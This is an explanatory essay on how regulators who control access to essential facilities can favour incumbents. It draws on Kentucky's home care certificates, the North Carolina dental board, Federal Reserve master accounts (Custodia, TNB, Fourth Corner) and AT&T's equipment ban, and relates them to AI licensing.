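# Incumbent advantage when regulators control access to critical infrastructure, and what it implies for AI licensing

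## How can control over access favour firms that already have it?

In some markets, a firm cannot trade until someone else lets it use a facility that the whole market depends on. A bank needs the central bank's payment system, a telephone company needs lines that reach other companies' customers, and a mobile operator needs radio spectrum. Whoever controls the facility can keep out firms that would do serious harm with it, but can also shelter existing firms from competition, intentionally or not. Economists and political scientists have argued about this since the 1950s, mostly over transport, banking, telecommunications and medicine. It now matters for artificial intelligence too, because a government that licensed advanced chips or the release of powerful models would be deciding who may compete with the few companies that already have such chips and models.

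A dispute over home care in Kentucky illustrates the problem. In 2017 Dipendra Tiwari, an accountant, and Kishor Sapkota, a home health aide, founded Grace Home Care to look after Nepali speakers in Louisville. Kentucky lets a home health company open only if the state certifies that the county needs it. Baptist Healthcare, which already offered home care there, opposed the application, and the state refused it because its formula put Louisville's unmet need at minus 929 patients. In *Tiwari et al v. Meier et al*, the federal judge Justin Walker (2020) assumed the founders' allegations were true, as judges do at that early stage of a case. On those facts, the formula had to show an unmet need of at least 250 patients for a new company to open, 125 for an existing agency to expand, and 50 for a hospital to start a home care business. Only six of Kentucky's 120 counties met the threshold for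 new companies. Kentucky checks safety through a separate licence, which the founders did not challenge.

They still lost. The appeals court found a rational connection between the law and legitimate aims such as cost efficiency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky's Need Law for Home Care Agency Valid, Sixth Cir. Says* (2022). The Supreme Court declined to review the case that November, according to Law360's *Dipendra Tiwari, et al., Petitioners v. Eric Friedlander*.

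Baptist Healthcare was the incumbent, a firm that already has access to the facility (in this case the certificate) and sells in the market that depends on it. Grace Home Care was the entrant, a firm that needs access to start competing. The state was the gatekeeper, the body that decides who gets access. Incumbent advantage is any benefit that existing firms get from the access rules, whether or not anyone intended it. Favouritism is narrower, and means treating an incumbent better than an entrant that poses the same risk. Safety gatekeeping means refusing access, or attaching conditions to it, because the applicant could cause serious harm. It may well produce incumbent advantage without favouritism.

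### Three kinds of gatekeeper

Sometimes the gatekeeper is an incumbent that owns the facility. A telephone company that agrees to carry a rival's calls helps that rival compete for its customers. Instead of refusing, it can charge so much for the connection that the rival cannot match its retail price, which antitrust lawyers call a price squeeze. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) points out that an owner may give up profit on the input and earn back more from its own customers. American courts have sometimes made owners share their facilities under the essential facilities doctrine.

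An independent regulator has no sales of its own to lose to new firms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, decides which prescription drugs may go on the market but sells none itself. If established firms do better under its rules, the reason must be what its officials know, what they fear or who puts pressure on them.

The last kind is a public body that incumbents help govern. North Carolina's state dental board has eight members, six of whom must be practising dentists elected by other dentists. When kiosks and salons began to whiten teeth for much less than dentists charged, dentists complained to the board. Rosch, writing for the Federal Trade Commission in *In the Matter of the North Carolina Board of Dental Examiners*, found that the complaints often mentioned the low prices but rarely any harm to customers. The board investigated without the involvement of its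 one consumer member and sent at least 47 letters ordering the newcomers and their suppliers to stop, though it had no legal power to issue such orders. It also wrote to shopping malls asking them not to rent space to whiteners, and many of the newcomers closed.

North Carolina's dental board argued that, as a state agency, it was exempt from antitrust law. Six Supreme Court justices disagreed, Doyle (2015) reported in *Supreme Court says 'open wide' to North Carolina teeth-whitening business*. Under the ruling, quoted in DrBicuspid's *FTC weighs in on dental boards after Supreme Court ruling*, active state supervision is an extra condition of immunity for a board controlled by active competitors. Commercial banks also help govern the regional Federal Reserve Banks, which decide who may hold the master account a bank needs to use the Fed's payment services directly.

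### Compliance costs and delay

Control over access favours incumbents most simply when it imposes a cost that does not grow with the size of the firm. Suppose a gatekeeper requires every supplier to run a safety programme costing $5 million a year. A firm with ten million customers pays 50 cents per customer, and a firm with 50,000 pays $100. If much of the cost comes at the start, the incumbent has already paid it and the entrant has not, which can change what incumbents want from the regulator. Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, quotes the economist Kip Viscusi on the American workplace standard for cotton dust: once the large firms had complied, they stopped asking for changes, presumably because the capital cost of compliance kept newcomers out. Salop and Scheffman note that a compulsory product standard may shut rivals out at almost no cost to a dominant firm. Most later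 theory concerns costs that rise with output, as Hviid and Olczak observe in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, whereas a fixed cost mainly affects whether a firm enters at all.

Delay works on the same decision. Take a hypothetical business that will be worth $100 million on the day it opens. It costs $30 million to set up, and the founders must spend that first, because the gatekeeper wants to inspect a finished operation. While they wait they burn $2 million a month on staff and rent. Investors discount future money at 1% a month. The value of entering after a wait of T months is then

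100/1.01^T − 2 × (1 − 1.01^−T)/0.01 − 30,

in millions of dollars, where the middle term is the present value of the monthly spending.

| Wait (months) | Present value of opening ($m) | Spending while waiting ($m) | Set-up cost ($m) | Value of entry ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 30 | 70.0 |
| 6 | 94.2 | 11.6 | 30 | 52.6 |
| 12 | 88.7 | 22.5 | 30 | 36.2 |
| 24 | 78.8 | 42.5 | 30 | 6.3 |
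| 30 | 74.2 | 51.6 | 30 | −7.4 |

Entry is worth about $53 million after a six-month wait but loses about $7 million after a 30-month wait, even though the gatekeeper grants access both times. Entry breaks even if the wait is just under 27 months. An incumbent launching the same business as a sideline could move its staff to other work while it waited. If that cut its monthly spending to zero, it would still gain about $44 million after a 30-month wait.

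Uncertainty about approval makes this worse. If the founders put the chance of refusal at one half, and refusal leaves them with nothing, entry has an expected value of only about $6 million with a six-month wait and an expected loss of about $8 million with a one-year wait. Founders who foresee this may never apply, so a gatekeeper's count of refusals will not include them.

Research on patents offers some evidence of how delay affects new firms. The US patent office assigns applications to examiners more or less at random, and some examiners are slower than others, so how long a firm waits depends partly on luck. *Quick or Broad Patents?* (Hegde, Ljungqvist and Raj, 2021) used this variation to isolate the effect of waiting, and found that delay reduced start-ups' growth in jobs and sales, their chances of survival and their access to outside capital. According to NBER's *Prompt Patent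 Approval Spurs Startup Growth*, a two-year delay did a start-up as much harm, on average, as rejection. Delay could plausibly do more harm to a firm waiting for access to an essential facility, because it cannot sell in the meantime, as a firm waiting for a patent usually can. However, a patent also brings a right to exclude others, which permission to use a facility does not, so the two kinds of delay are not fully comparable.

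### Criteria and familiarity

A regulator that controls access has to define a suitable applicant, and the firms it already trusts are the obvious models. This was a problem for three decades among American credit-rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began to give special weight to ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies because, reasonably, it wanted ratings that the market already relied on. But other laws and rules came to depend on the same label, and an agency without it could hardly become nationally recognised. The Senate Banking Committee's *Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006* (2006), a report recommending reform, called this a "Catch 22". Some applicants, including a leading Japanese agency, had waited a decade without a final decision. Only five firms held the designation, and the two largest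 took about 80% of the industry's revenue. When the SEC proposed in 1997 to make national recognition part of a formal definition, the Justice Department warned of a "nearly insurmountable barrier" to entry.

Better criteria would not remove the advantage of being known. Carpenter, a political scientist, asked what would happen if all firms had equal political influence and equal quality. He modelled an agency, much like the FDA, that wants to keep its reputation for protecting the public. Each product does harm at a true rate μ, which the agency cannot see. What it sees is trial results, which build up over time as

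X(t) = μt + σz(t),

that is, the true harm plus random noise. The agency revises its estimate of μ as results arrive, and after a review of length t its remaining uncertainty is

S(t) = 1/(1/v + t/σ²),

where v is its uncertainty on the first day. Approval is hard to take back, because a recall tells the public that the agency made a mistake. So the agency does not approve as soon as a product looks worth its risk. It holds out for an extra margin of safety, and that margin shrinks as S(t) falls.

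If some firms are more careful than others, an agency that has already judged many products from one firm has a fair idea of how careful that firm is, so v starts lower. In an invented example with time in years, σ² is 1, and v is 2 for an unknown firm and 1.1 for a familiar one. The agency needs 18 months to bring its uncertainty down to 0.5 for the unknown firm and 13 months for the familiar one. This gap can arise even when the two products are equally safe and the agency is not trying to favour the incumbent. Carpenter shows that, if approval comes early enough in the review, a known firm with a somewhat worse than average safety history can even be approved faster than an unknown firm with identical trial data.

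He finds a separate advantage for the first entrant. Patients press the agency to approve a drug when they have no treatment, and mostly stop once they have one. If 100,000 people have a disease and the first drug cures 60% of them, that drug has 60,000 potential beneficiaries. An equally good second drug can cure only 60% of the remaining 40,000, or 24,000, so the agency has less reason to hurry. Under fairly mild assumptions, some early entrants keep this advantage even when later drugs are better. The advantage weakens when new products arrive often, because an agency that expects more cures soon has less reason to rush the first.

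Whether the familiar firm's five-month lead counts as favouritism depends on what "the same risk" means. If it means true risk, which nobody can observe, then any regulator that learns from experience shows favouritism. It is more useful to define it as risk as the gatekeeper can judge it from the evidence. The lead is then an incumbent advantage, and it becomes favouritism when it lasts longer than it takes to gather the missing evidence, or when the entrant has no way to supply that evidence.

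### Lobbying

Incumbents can also ask for rules that suit them. George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and has it run for its own benefit. A regulator that has come to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public is usually said to be captured. Stigler explained that an industry would rather have control over entry than cash because new firms arrive to share a subsidy until little is left for anyone, whereas a limit on entry keeps the gains with existing firms. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let any new trunk airline start since the Board's creation in 1938. Texas and Louisiana capped loads at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railways, but at 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one.

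It is less obvious why a firm would lobby for a rule that raises its own costs. Salop and Scheffman worked this out for a market with one dominant firm and many small rivals. A costly rule makes the rivals sell less at any given price, so the price rises, and the dominant firm gains if the price goes up by more than its own average cost. In their model the fraction of the rivals' extra cost that reaches the price is

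1/(1 + ε/((1 − m)η)),

where m is the dominant firm's market share, ε measures how sharply buyers cut back when the price rises, and η how readily the small rivals expand. With a 60% share, ε of 1 and η of 5, the fraction is two thirds. A rule that adds $3 to the rivals' cost of producing one more unit lifts the price by $2, and the dominant firm profits as long as its own cost per unit goes up by less than that. ProMarket (2022), looking back on fifty years of Stigler's article, cites Hewlett Packard, which pushed for stricter environmental controls as a way to raise its rivals' costs.

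A rule is not necessarily bad because incumbents like it. In *20 Years of Raising Rivals' Costs*, Scheffman and Higgins agree that getting the government to exclude a rival can be very cost-effective, but stress that a strategy which hurts competitors need not hurt competition. Evidence that firms wanted to exclude rivals also does not prove that they succeeded. Scheffman had earlier worked on a government investigation of the big oil companies, which were suspected of squeezing independent petrol sellers. The companies' internal papers showed great worry about the independents and contained hints of plans to exclude them, yet the independents were gaining market share, partly because the big companies were selling them surplus production. Scheffman concluded that investigators should check the basic facts before turning to a theory. Nor do the largest firms always benefit most from regulation.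 Stigler recorded that under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8%.

Stigler advised scholars to infer a policy's purpose from who gains by it. Carpenter objects that a neutral agency that learns from experience also ends up helping large, old firms, so their gains cannot show that anyone captured the agency. Researchers have measured faster drug approvals for larger companies, which fits both theories. More detailed evidence could distinguish them. If learning is the cause, the advantage of size should shrink after accounting for how many applications a firm has made before, and a firm's safety record should affect how quickly its drugs are approved. The head start of early products should also depend on how well patients are organised, whereas under capture it would depend on the producers. Learning and capture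 can operate together, and in Carpenter's model a firm's political influence increases the benefit of arriving early.

His model takes the flow of applications as given, so it leaves out potential entrants that never applied because of the cost and delay. It therefore probably understates the total advantage.

### Two errors and a test

A gatekeeper can err by admitting a dangerous firm or by refusing a safe one. If it admits a dangerous firm, the public can see who was harmed and who approved the firm. If it refuses a safe one, customers do not miss the service that never opened, and the only party sure to complain is the applicant, who is expected to complain anyway. Historians trace much of the FDA's later authority to its refusal of thalidomide, a drug that turned out to cause severe birth defects. Agencies rarely seem to build a reputation by approving safe products promptly. A gatekeeper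 that guards its reputation will therefore lean towards refusal and delay, which incumbents would also want. Better information can reduce both kinds of error, but without it the gatekeeper can make fewer errors of one kind only by making more of the other.

Two questions help distinguish favouritism from honest caution: whether the gatekeeper treated applicants of equal risk equally, and whether harm rose when access widened. Kentucky's thresholds fail the first test because they depended on who was applying, not on how safely the applicant would care for patients. The appeals court did not have to settle that, because it asked only whether the law had some rational basis. The Kentucky case provides little evidence on the second question. Walker cites research finding no explosion in health costs in states that repealed such laws, but that finding concerns costs rather than harm to patients.

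The two questions have to be considered together. Unequal treatment may reflect a real difference in danger that outsiders cannot see, and often the only way to check is to look at what happens after access widens. Total harm may rise then just because more people are using the service, so it is better to compare harm per customer or per transaction before and after the change, ideally also against a place where the rules stayed the same.

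## Why have legally eligible banks been refused Federal Reserve accounts?

The Federal Reserve, the central bank of the United States, consists of a Board of Governors in Washington and twelve regional Reserve Banks. The Reserve Banks run payment systems that carry trillions of dollars a day, and a bank needs a master account at one of them to use those systems directly. Congress has defined which institutions are eligible, and for about a century eligibility was enough in practice. But since 2015, Reserve Banks have refused some eligible banks and kept others waiting for years. Most of these banks had no federal deposit insurance or federal supervisor, and they planned unusual businesses, such as serving cannabis shops or cryptocurrency companies. They may well have been riskier than the ordinary banks they would have competed with.

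### What a master account does

When a customer of one bank pays a customer of another, money has to move between the banks as well. If both banks have master accounts, the Fed subtracts the sum from one account and adds it to the other. *From Cannabis to Crypto* (Hill, 2023) describes the services that depend on these accounts. Fedwire carries large single transfers, such as the payment for a house, and handled about $4 trillion a day when Hill wrote. FedACH, the Fed's automated clearinghouse, carries batches of smaller payments such as wages. The largest private system, run by an association of commercial banks called The Clearing House, also settles through accounts at the Reserve Banks.

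A bank without a master account can pay another bank, known as a correspondent, to send and receive money for it. This costs more than having an account, and the bank can lose money if the correspondent fails. The correspondent can end the arrangement, and the Reserve Banks claim the power to do so at any time. Their rules also exclude Fedwire transfers from such arrangements. Judge Timothy Tymkovich, dissenting in the Tenth Circuit's *Custodia Bank, Inc. v. Federal Reserve Board of Governors* (2026), wrote that the stigma of a refusal by the Fed makes a willing correspondent harder to find. A correspondent may also compete for the same customers as the bank it serves, which gives it a reason to overcharge, just as a telephone company has when it carries a rival's calls.

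### From a one-page form to years of review

In *Opening a Federal Reserve Account* (2023), a study based on interviews and court documents, Hill found that for many years an eligible bank filled in a one-page form and had its account within a week. More recently, Reserve Banks have spent years on requests from unusual banks. Hill also found that most Reserve Banks do not explain how to apply, and that outsiders cannot tell whether the Reserve Bank or the Board makes the decision.

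The first refusal that Tymkovich knew of came in 2015. Colorado had legalised cannabis, and its regulators had chartered Fourth Corner Credit Union to serve the industry. But cannabis was still illegal under federal law, so handling the industry's money broke federal rules against money laundering. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City turned Fourth Corner down, citing its focus on cannabis and its lack of a track record. Fourth Corner sued, and Hill reports that the three appeal judges each reached a different conclusion. One thought the credit union would break the law, one thought the case was premature because Fourth Corner had changed its plans, and one, Robert Bacharach, thought the law entitled it to an account.

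Fourth Corner applied again with a formal promise not to serve cannabis businesses until federal law allowed it. In February 2018 the Kansas City Fed agreed to open an account if the credit union obtained insurance for its members' deposits. Fourth Corner could not get insurance, so it never received the account. The first refusal does not look like favouritism, since an established bank with the same plan would have broken the same law. The second decision is harder to judge, because Congress required only that a credit union be eligible to apply for insurance. But the Kansas City Fed had some reason to doubt the promise, since Fourth Corner had planned to serve cannabis businesses, and it had earlier called a similar promise "something of a sleight of hand".

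TNB (The Narrow Bank) had a plan that was much safer for its depositors. It would take large deposits from institutional investors, keep the money at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and pass on part of the interest the Fed paid. It would make no loans, so it could not lose money on bad ones. TNB began trying to open an account in 2017 and sued about a year later. In 2020 a court dismissed the case as premature because the New York Fed had not yet decided. TNB was still waiting in 2023, according to Hill.

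In TNB's case, the Board worried that the bank could complicate monetary policy and draw deposits away from ordinary banks, which would then have to pay more for the money they lend. That might threaten financial stability, particularly if depositors rushed to TNB in a panic, but it would also reduce incumbents' profits. The objection therefore doesn't show whether the Board was protecting the financial system or existing banks. Nor does it explain why TNB still had no answer after six years, since the New York Fed could have refused the account if it thought the business too dangerous. By not deciding, the New York Fed kept TNB out of the market and gave the court a reason not to rule.

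### The 2022 guidelines

In August 2022 the Board published guidelines for how Reserve Banks should evaluate account requests. An applicant must be legally eligible and have a sound legal basis for its operations. It must not create undue risk to the Reserve Bank, the payment system or financial stability. It also must not facilitate crimes such as money laundering or interfere with monetary policy. Reserve Banks consider an applicant's finances, internal controls, computer security and management, among other things. The guidelines set no threshold for approval, and an applicant that meets every requirement still has no right to an account.

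They also sort applicants into three tiers. Tier 1 institutions have federal deposit insurance and get the lightest review. Tier 2 institutions lack federal insurance but have a federal supervisor, and the Fed must also oversee any holding company that owns them. Tier 3 covers all other eligible institutions, which generally get the strictest review.

The tiers therefore depend on who already supervises a bank, not directly on what it plans to do. There is a good argument for this. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2026) explains that running the payment system does not give the Fed authority to regulate the firms that use it. A Reserve Bank starts with better information about a bank that a federal agency already examines, much as the drug regulator in Carpenter's model knows more about a company it has dealt with before. Extra review of unfamiliar banks then gives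 incumbents an advantage, but it is not necessarily favouritism.

The criteria also came from the supervision of existing banks. The Federal Reserve Board's *Guidelines for Evaluating Account and Services Requests* (2022), a draft from March of that year, notes that supervisors commonly use the same factors for federally insured institutions. Those factors are a natural starting point, but they may fit badly when a bank makes no loans, since much of what supervisors worry about is lending. The fairness of the tiers depends largely on whether a Tier 3 bank can move up a tier, as Custodia Bank tried to do, or supply the missing evidence.

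### Custodia's application

Custodia holds a type of charter that Wyoming created in 2019 for banks that serve cryptocurrency companies. Such a bank may take deposits but may not lend, and must back every dollar of deposits with cash or similarly safe assets. Custodia promised to hold at least $1.08 for each dollar during its first three years. It planned to look after customers' cryptocurrency without putting any on its own balance sheet, and to earn its income from fees. It also planned to issue its own crypto token for payments, which the Board later called "novel and untested".

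Custodia applied for a master account in October 2020. In January 2021 the Kansas City Fed confirmed that the bank was eligible and said it saw "no showstoppers". In August 2021 Custodia also applied to join the Federal Reserve System, which would have given it a federal supervisor and, under the later guidelines, a route into Tier 2. By June 2022 it had received no decision, so it sued. Two months later the guidelines put it in Tier 3, and in November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in a fraud.

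In the Tenth Circuit's *Custodia Bank, Inc. v. Federal Reserve Board of Governors* (2025), Tymkovich wrote that soon after FTX failed, the Board told the Kansas City Fed that it should refuse the application. By his account, the Kansas City Fed then drafted a letter of refusal, which the Board marked up and sent back. On 27 January 2023, after 27 months, the Board rejected Custodia's application for membership, and a few hours later the Kansas City Fed refused it an account. One of the Kansas City Fed's reasons was that Custodia had no federal supervisor.

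This resembles the circular requirement that new credit-rating agencies faced. Custodia applied for Federal Reserve membership, which would have given it a federal supervisor. The Board refused, and the lack of a federal supervisor then counted against Custodia's request for an account. The Board may have thought the bank unsound, which would explain both refusals. But in that case membership was not an independent way for Custodia to prove itself, because the Board would have supervised it and was also advising on the account.

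Custodia complained that established banks such as BNY Mellon already offered the crypto services it wanted to sell. Refusing Custodia an account would be favouritism if the risks were equal, but they may not have been. A large, diversified bank can survive losses on one line of business, and the Kansas City Fed objected that Custodia was "narrowly focused on crypto-asset activities". But Custodia would have held more safe assets than it owed depositors. The courts never weighed these points, because Custodia argued only that the Fed had no right to refuse an eligible bank and did not challenge its reasons.

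### The case over discretion

The lawsuit depended on two clauses. The Federal Reserve Act of 1913 provides that a Reserve Bank "may receive" deposits, and a 1980 law provides that the Fed's services "shall be available to nonmember depository institutions". The Fed had originally offered most of its payment services only to member banks, free of charge, and in return those banks kept reserves at the Fed that earned no interest. When interest rates rose in the 1970s, this became a poor bargain and banks began to leave. So in 1980 Congress made nonmembers hold reserves too, opened the services to them and told the Fed to charge everyone the same fees.

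A district judge ruled for the Fed in March 2024, and the appeals court agreed 2–1 on 31 October 2025. Judge David Ebel, writing for the majority, held that "may" gives Reserve Banks a choice. He read the 1980 clause as a rule about prices, because it appears in a list of pricing principles addressed to the Board, and the Board does not open accounts. He doubted that Congress would have hidden so large a change there. In his view, the clause opened the services to non-members as a class. He compared it to telling a nineteenth-century law school to admit women graduates. The school would have to consider women but would not have to accept every woman who applied.

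Ebel also relied on a 2022 law known as the Toomey amendment, which requires the Board to keep a public database showing what type of institution made each master account request and whether the Fed approved or rejected it. Ebel reasoned that Congress must have expected some eligible banks to be turned away, since every type of institution listed is legally eligible.

Tymkovich read "shall" as an order. He wrote that "ducks are birds" means the same as "all ducks are birds", so a law that opens services to non-members opens them to every non-member. Under the majority's reading, the Kansas City Fed could accept non-members as a class and then reject them one at a time. The 1980 law had also added non-members to the list of institutions whose deposits a Reserve Bank may receive, so the services clause was redundant if it did no more than that. Tymkovich thought the Toomey amendment was meant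 only to expose what the Fed was doing, and its sponsor, former senator Patrick Toomey, told the court the same.

Hill had already reached the same reading as Tymkovich after reviewing a century of Fed practice. The Fed had approved almost every applicant, but that history is weaker evidence than it looks because almost no institutions like Custodia had applied. Ebel noted that of the 540 institutions with accounts at the Kansas City Fed in November 2023, only one had neither federal insurance nor a federal supervisor, and it had had both when it opened its account.

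The two judges also disagreed about the consequences. If the law leaves the choice to the Reserve Bank, a court cannot order it to open an account. Tymkovich asked the Kansas City Fed's lawyer how else a judge could review a refusal, and the lawyer had no answer. Ebel thought it would be worse if the Fed could not keep out a dangerous bank. Tymkovich replied that the Fed could admit such a bank and then restrict it, for instance by demanding larger balances, capping its transfers or denying it emergency loans.

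In March 2026, only three of the ten participating judges voted to rehear the case. Bacharach, who had sided with Fourth Corner on the same question, was not one of the three. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 16 November 2026, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court denies petition to review Federal Reserve master account lawsuit* (2026). The Court's refusal leaves the ruling in place but does not endorse it. The journal's publisher, the American Bankers Association, had urged the appeals court to rule for the Fed, warning that without discretion the Fed could not keep its payment services safe.

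### Banks' influence over the decision

Custodia also argued that its competitors helped run the body that refused it. Each Reserve Bank has nine directors. Member banks elect six of them, three to represent the banks and three to represent the public, and the Board of Governors appoints the other three. The majority answered that the Reserve Bank's president decides on accounts and that the three directors who represent banks have no vote in choosing the president.

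That is true, but half of the six directors who do choose the president owe their seats to votes by member banks. Tymkovich raised the point in his 2026 dissent, where he described the boards as private citizens whom private banks help select. His concern was constitutional: he thought that an official with so much unreviewable power ought to be appointed in the way the Constitution prescribes for officers of the United States. (His 2025 dissent gives a different account of the process, in which the chair of the directors serves as president. The majority's version matches the statute.)

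The banks have much less influence than the incumbent dentists who ran North Carolina's dental board and decided to act against newcomers. The Board of Governors, whose members the US President appoints, must also approve each Reserve Bank president. If the Board pressed for Custodia's refusal, as Tymkovich believed, the decisive pressure came from public officials rather than from people elected by rival banks. The structure gives reason to suspect that member banks intervened, but neither opinion cites evidence that any did.

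### What the public database can show

The Congressional Research Service counted the applications in the public database and found that Reserve Banks approved three from Tier 3 and none from Tier 2 between December 2022 and May 2026. About half of the Tier 3 applicants withdrew or were turned down, and several were still waiting, some for years. However, 357 uninsured institutions held accounts in May 2026, about 4% of all holders. Most were foreign banks or state credit unions.

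These figures show that new kinds of banks rarely get accounts, but not whether the Fed favours incumbents, because they include no measure of risk. A high refusal rate could result from the Fed protecting existing banks, or from most Tier 3 applicants having poor controls against money laundering. Withdrawals are also ambiguous, since an applicant may withdraw because the Reserve Bank has hinted at a refusal, because the applicant has run out of money while waiting, or because its owners have changed their minds. The figures also leave out banks that never applied.

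The lack of Tier 2 approvals seems odd, since these applicants have a federal supervisor and should get an easier review than Tier 3 applicants. One possible explanation is that some Tier 2 applications were recent. In December 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal regulator, conditionally approved charters for five crypto firms, including Circle and Ripple. There are also so few cases that one or two decisions could change the pattern.

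A researcher looking for favouritism would need to compare applicants with similar reserves, controls and customers, and then see what harm the approved ones did. The database gives dates and outcomes but not reasons, and the Kansas City Fed did not publish its letter refusing Custodia. Hill (2023), in *Transparency at Federal Reserve Banks*, suggested that Congress could make Reserve Banks release their access decisions. Published reasons would let an applicant see what evidence it had failed to provide and let outsiders check whether the Fed asks the same of everyone, though they would not settle what the true risk was.

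### Limited access

A gatekeeper that cannot tell whether an applicant is safe can also grant it partial access. In March 2026 the crypto firm Kraken, which has the same type of Wyoming charter as Custodia, received a limited master account for a 12-month trial. Michelle Bowman, the Board's vice chair for supervision, called the trial a chance for the Fed to test and learn. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, objected that the Fed had started the trial before asking for public comment.

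Two months later, the Federal Reserve Board (2026) proposed to offer a restricted "payment account" more widely. Only institutions already eligible for a master account could apply, and a Reserve Bank would typically decide within 90 days. LexBlog lists the services account holders could use, including Fedwire and FedNow, the Fed's instant payment system. All of these services can automatically reject a payment that would overdraw the account.

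Suppose a bank has $10 million in its account in the morning. It has to pay out $50 million at ten o'clock and expects to receive $45 million at three. With an ordinary account, the Fed might let it run $40 million into debt for five hours. If the bank failed at noon, the Fed would be left with a $40 million claim on it. With a payment account, the Fed's system would block any payments beyond the $10 million already there, so the Fed would lose nothing. The reasoning behind the other restrictions is similar.

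| Restriction | Risk it limits | Cost to the account holder |
|---|---|---|
| No overdrafts during the day | Fed losses if the holder fails | Must have the money before paying |
| No emergency loans from the Fed | Fed losses on those loans | No central bank help in a run |
| No interest | Large sums parked at the Fed | Loses the income on its balance |
| Limit on the closing balance, never above $1 billion | The same, including a sudden rush of deposits | Cannot hold more there overnight, however fast it grows |
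| No clearinghouse, cheque or cash services | Payments that could overdraw the account | Needs another bank for these |

American Banker's *Fed advances 'skinny' payment accounts for nonbanks* reports the $1 billion ceiling. Below it, each holder's limit would depend on how much it expected to pay out. The Federal Reserve Board (2026) explained in a notice of the proposed rule that it would withhold interest to keep balances small and the account focused on payments.

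The three banks that sued would have fared very differently under this proposal. Custodia expected to earn its income from fees, so it could probably have managed without interest or loans from the Fed. But Wyoming created its type of charter partly so that crypto companies could pay their staff in dollars, and wages usually go through the clearinghouse, so Custodia might still have needed a correspondent bank to handle them. TNB would have gained nothing, because its whole business was earning interest from the Fed. At a hypothetical rate of 4%, a payment account would have deprived it of $40 million a year on $1 billion in deposits at the Fed. Fourth Corner's problem was the source of its customers' money, which a cap on credit does not address.

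Governor Michael Barr cast the only vote against the Federal Reserve's payment account proposal. Barr (2026), in *Statement on Payment Account Proposal*, supported a limited account but thought the safeguards against money laundering and terrorist financing were inadequate, because the Fed would not examine how well account holders it does not supervise follow the rules. He had dissented from an earlier version in December 2025 on similar grounds. According to Morrison Foerster's *Federal Reserve Requests Comments on Proposal Detailing Payment Account*, Reserve Banks could ask for the results of money-laundering examinations by others. Still, reading another agency's report is a weaker check than an inspection, and a bank could launder a great deal of money without overdrawing its account. Governor Lisa Cook gave more weight to the experience Reserve Banks have gained with such applicants.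 Cook (2026), in *Statement on Payment Account Proposal*, thought the plan could make room for new business models while reducing the main risks to Reserve Banks.

Bank lobbies raised two kinds of objection to the Fed's proposed "skinny" accounts. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, joined other trade groups in arguing that access to the clearinghouse would create unacceptable risk, since many account holders might have no federal supervisor. These groups also supported paying no interest on the accounts. *Community banks push back on Fed's 'skinny' account proposal* (Volkova, 2026) reports that more than two dozen community banks worried about a competitive disadvantage. The first objection concerns harm, and the Fed could test it. The second, taken by itself, is a complaint about competition, though it would have more force if the new account holders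 escaped the cost of rules that community banks must follow. *Banks Press Fed on Oversight as FinTechs Seek ACH Access* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that financial technology firms asked for the clearinghouse access that the proposal withholds. Critics inside and outside banking wanted a better plan for account holders that fail, according to Law360's *Fed's 'Skinny' Accounts Need Failure Safeguards, Critics Say*. An account that cannot run up debts protects the Fed, but customers of a failed account holder may still be unable to reach their money.

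Britain has gone further. In July 2017 the Bank of England opened its settlement system to payment firms without banking licences, and in April 2018 the money transfer company TransferWise, now called Wise, became the first to use its own account. This trial has run longer than Kraken's, but successful entry alone does not show that wider access was safe. Testing that would require comparing fraud, failed payments and lost customer money per transaction at firms with accounts and at similar firms that still rely on a bank.

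The White House has asked the Fed to consider a similar step. The day before the Board published its proposal, an executive order gave the Fed 120 days to report on whether uninsured banks and non-banks should have more direct access. The deadline passed on 16 September 2026 without published conclusions, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Deadline Passes as Payment Access Debate Continues* (2026). The payment account was also still a proposal then, although the Fed was expected to finish work on it by the end of the year. On 1 December the Federal Reserve Board (2026) finalized a different rule, which lets banks use intermediaries to send money through FedNow.

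Meanwhile the Board has encouraged Reserve Banks to stop deciding on Tier 3 applications until it finishes work on its proposal. The pause makes some sense because it avoids judging similar banks under two sets of rules, but it also delays the applicants the proposal is supposed to help. By 17 September the Board's request was 120 days old, longer than the 90 days a typical review is meant to take. The delay does not hurt existing banks or Kraken, which received its account before the pause and can use it while its rivals wait.

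## Did network safety justify keeping rival equipment off telephone lines?

For much of the twentieth century, Americans could connect a telephone, switchboard or answering machine to the network only if the telephone company had supplied it. The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) argued that other firms' equipment could damage the network and injure repair workers. Engineers could measure these dangers, unlike those the Federal Reserve feared from Custodia and TNB, and in 1970 an expert panel confirmed that they were real. But the panel also found that a programme of standards and certification could control them, so safety was a good reason to check rival equipment but did not require AT&T to control the checks.

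Before 1956, AT&T had a monopoly on long-distance calls, and on local service in areas with more than 80% of the country's telephones. *Litton Systems, Inc. v. American Telephone and Telegraph Company* (1983), a Second Circuit appeal ruling in an antitrust case, describes that monopoly as lawful. It explains that AT&T also kept a monopoly on equipment, long after Alexander Graham Bell's patents had expired, by cutting off customers who attached anyone else's. The ban was part of AT&T's tariff, the prices and conditions it filed with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service. AT&T was therefore the incumbent equipment supplier and also controlled rivals' access to the network.

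### How a telephone could do harm

The most serious danger was electric shock. *Transmission and Protection Considerations*, a chapter of the National Academy of Sciences panel's 1970 report, explains that a badly made or installed device could put 110 volts from the electricity supply onto a telephone line. The line's existing protectors would usually not respond to that voltage, which could kill a worker who touched the wires. Telephone workers spliced cables with bare hands because the wires were too fine to handle in rubber gloves, and one cable could hold up to 2,700 pairs.

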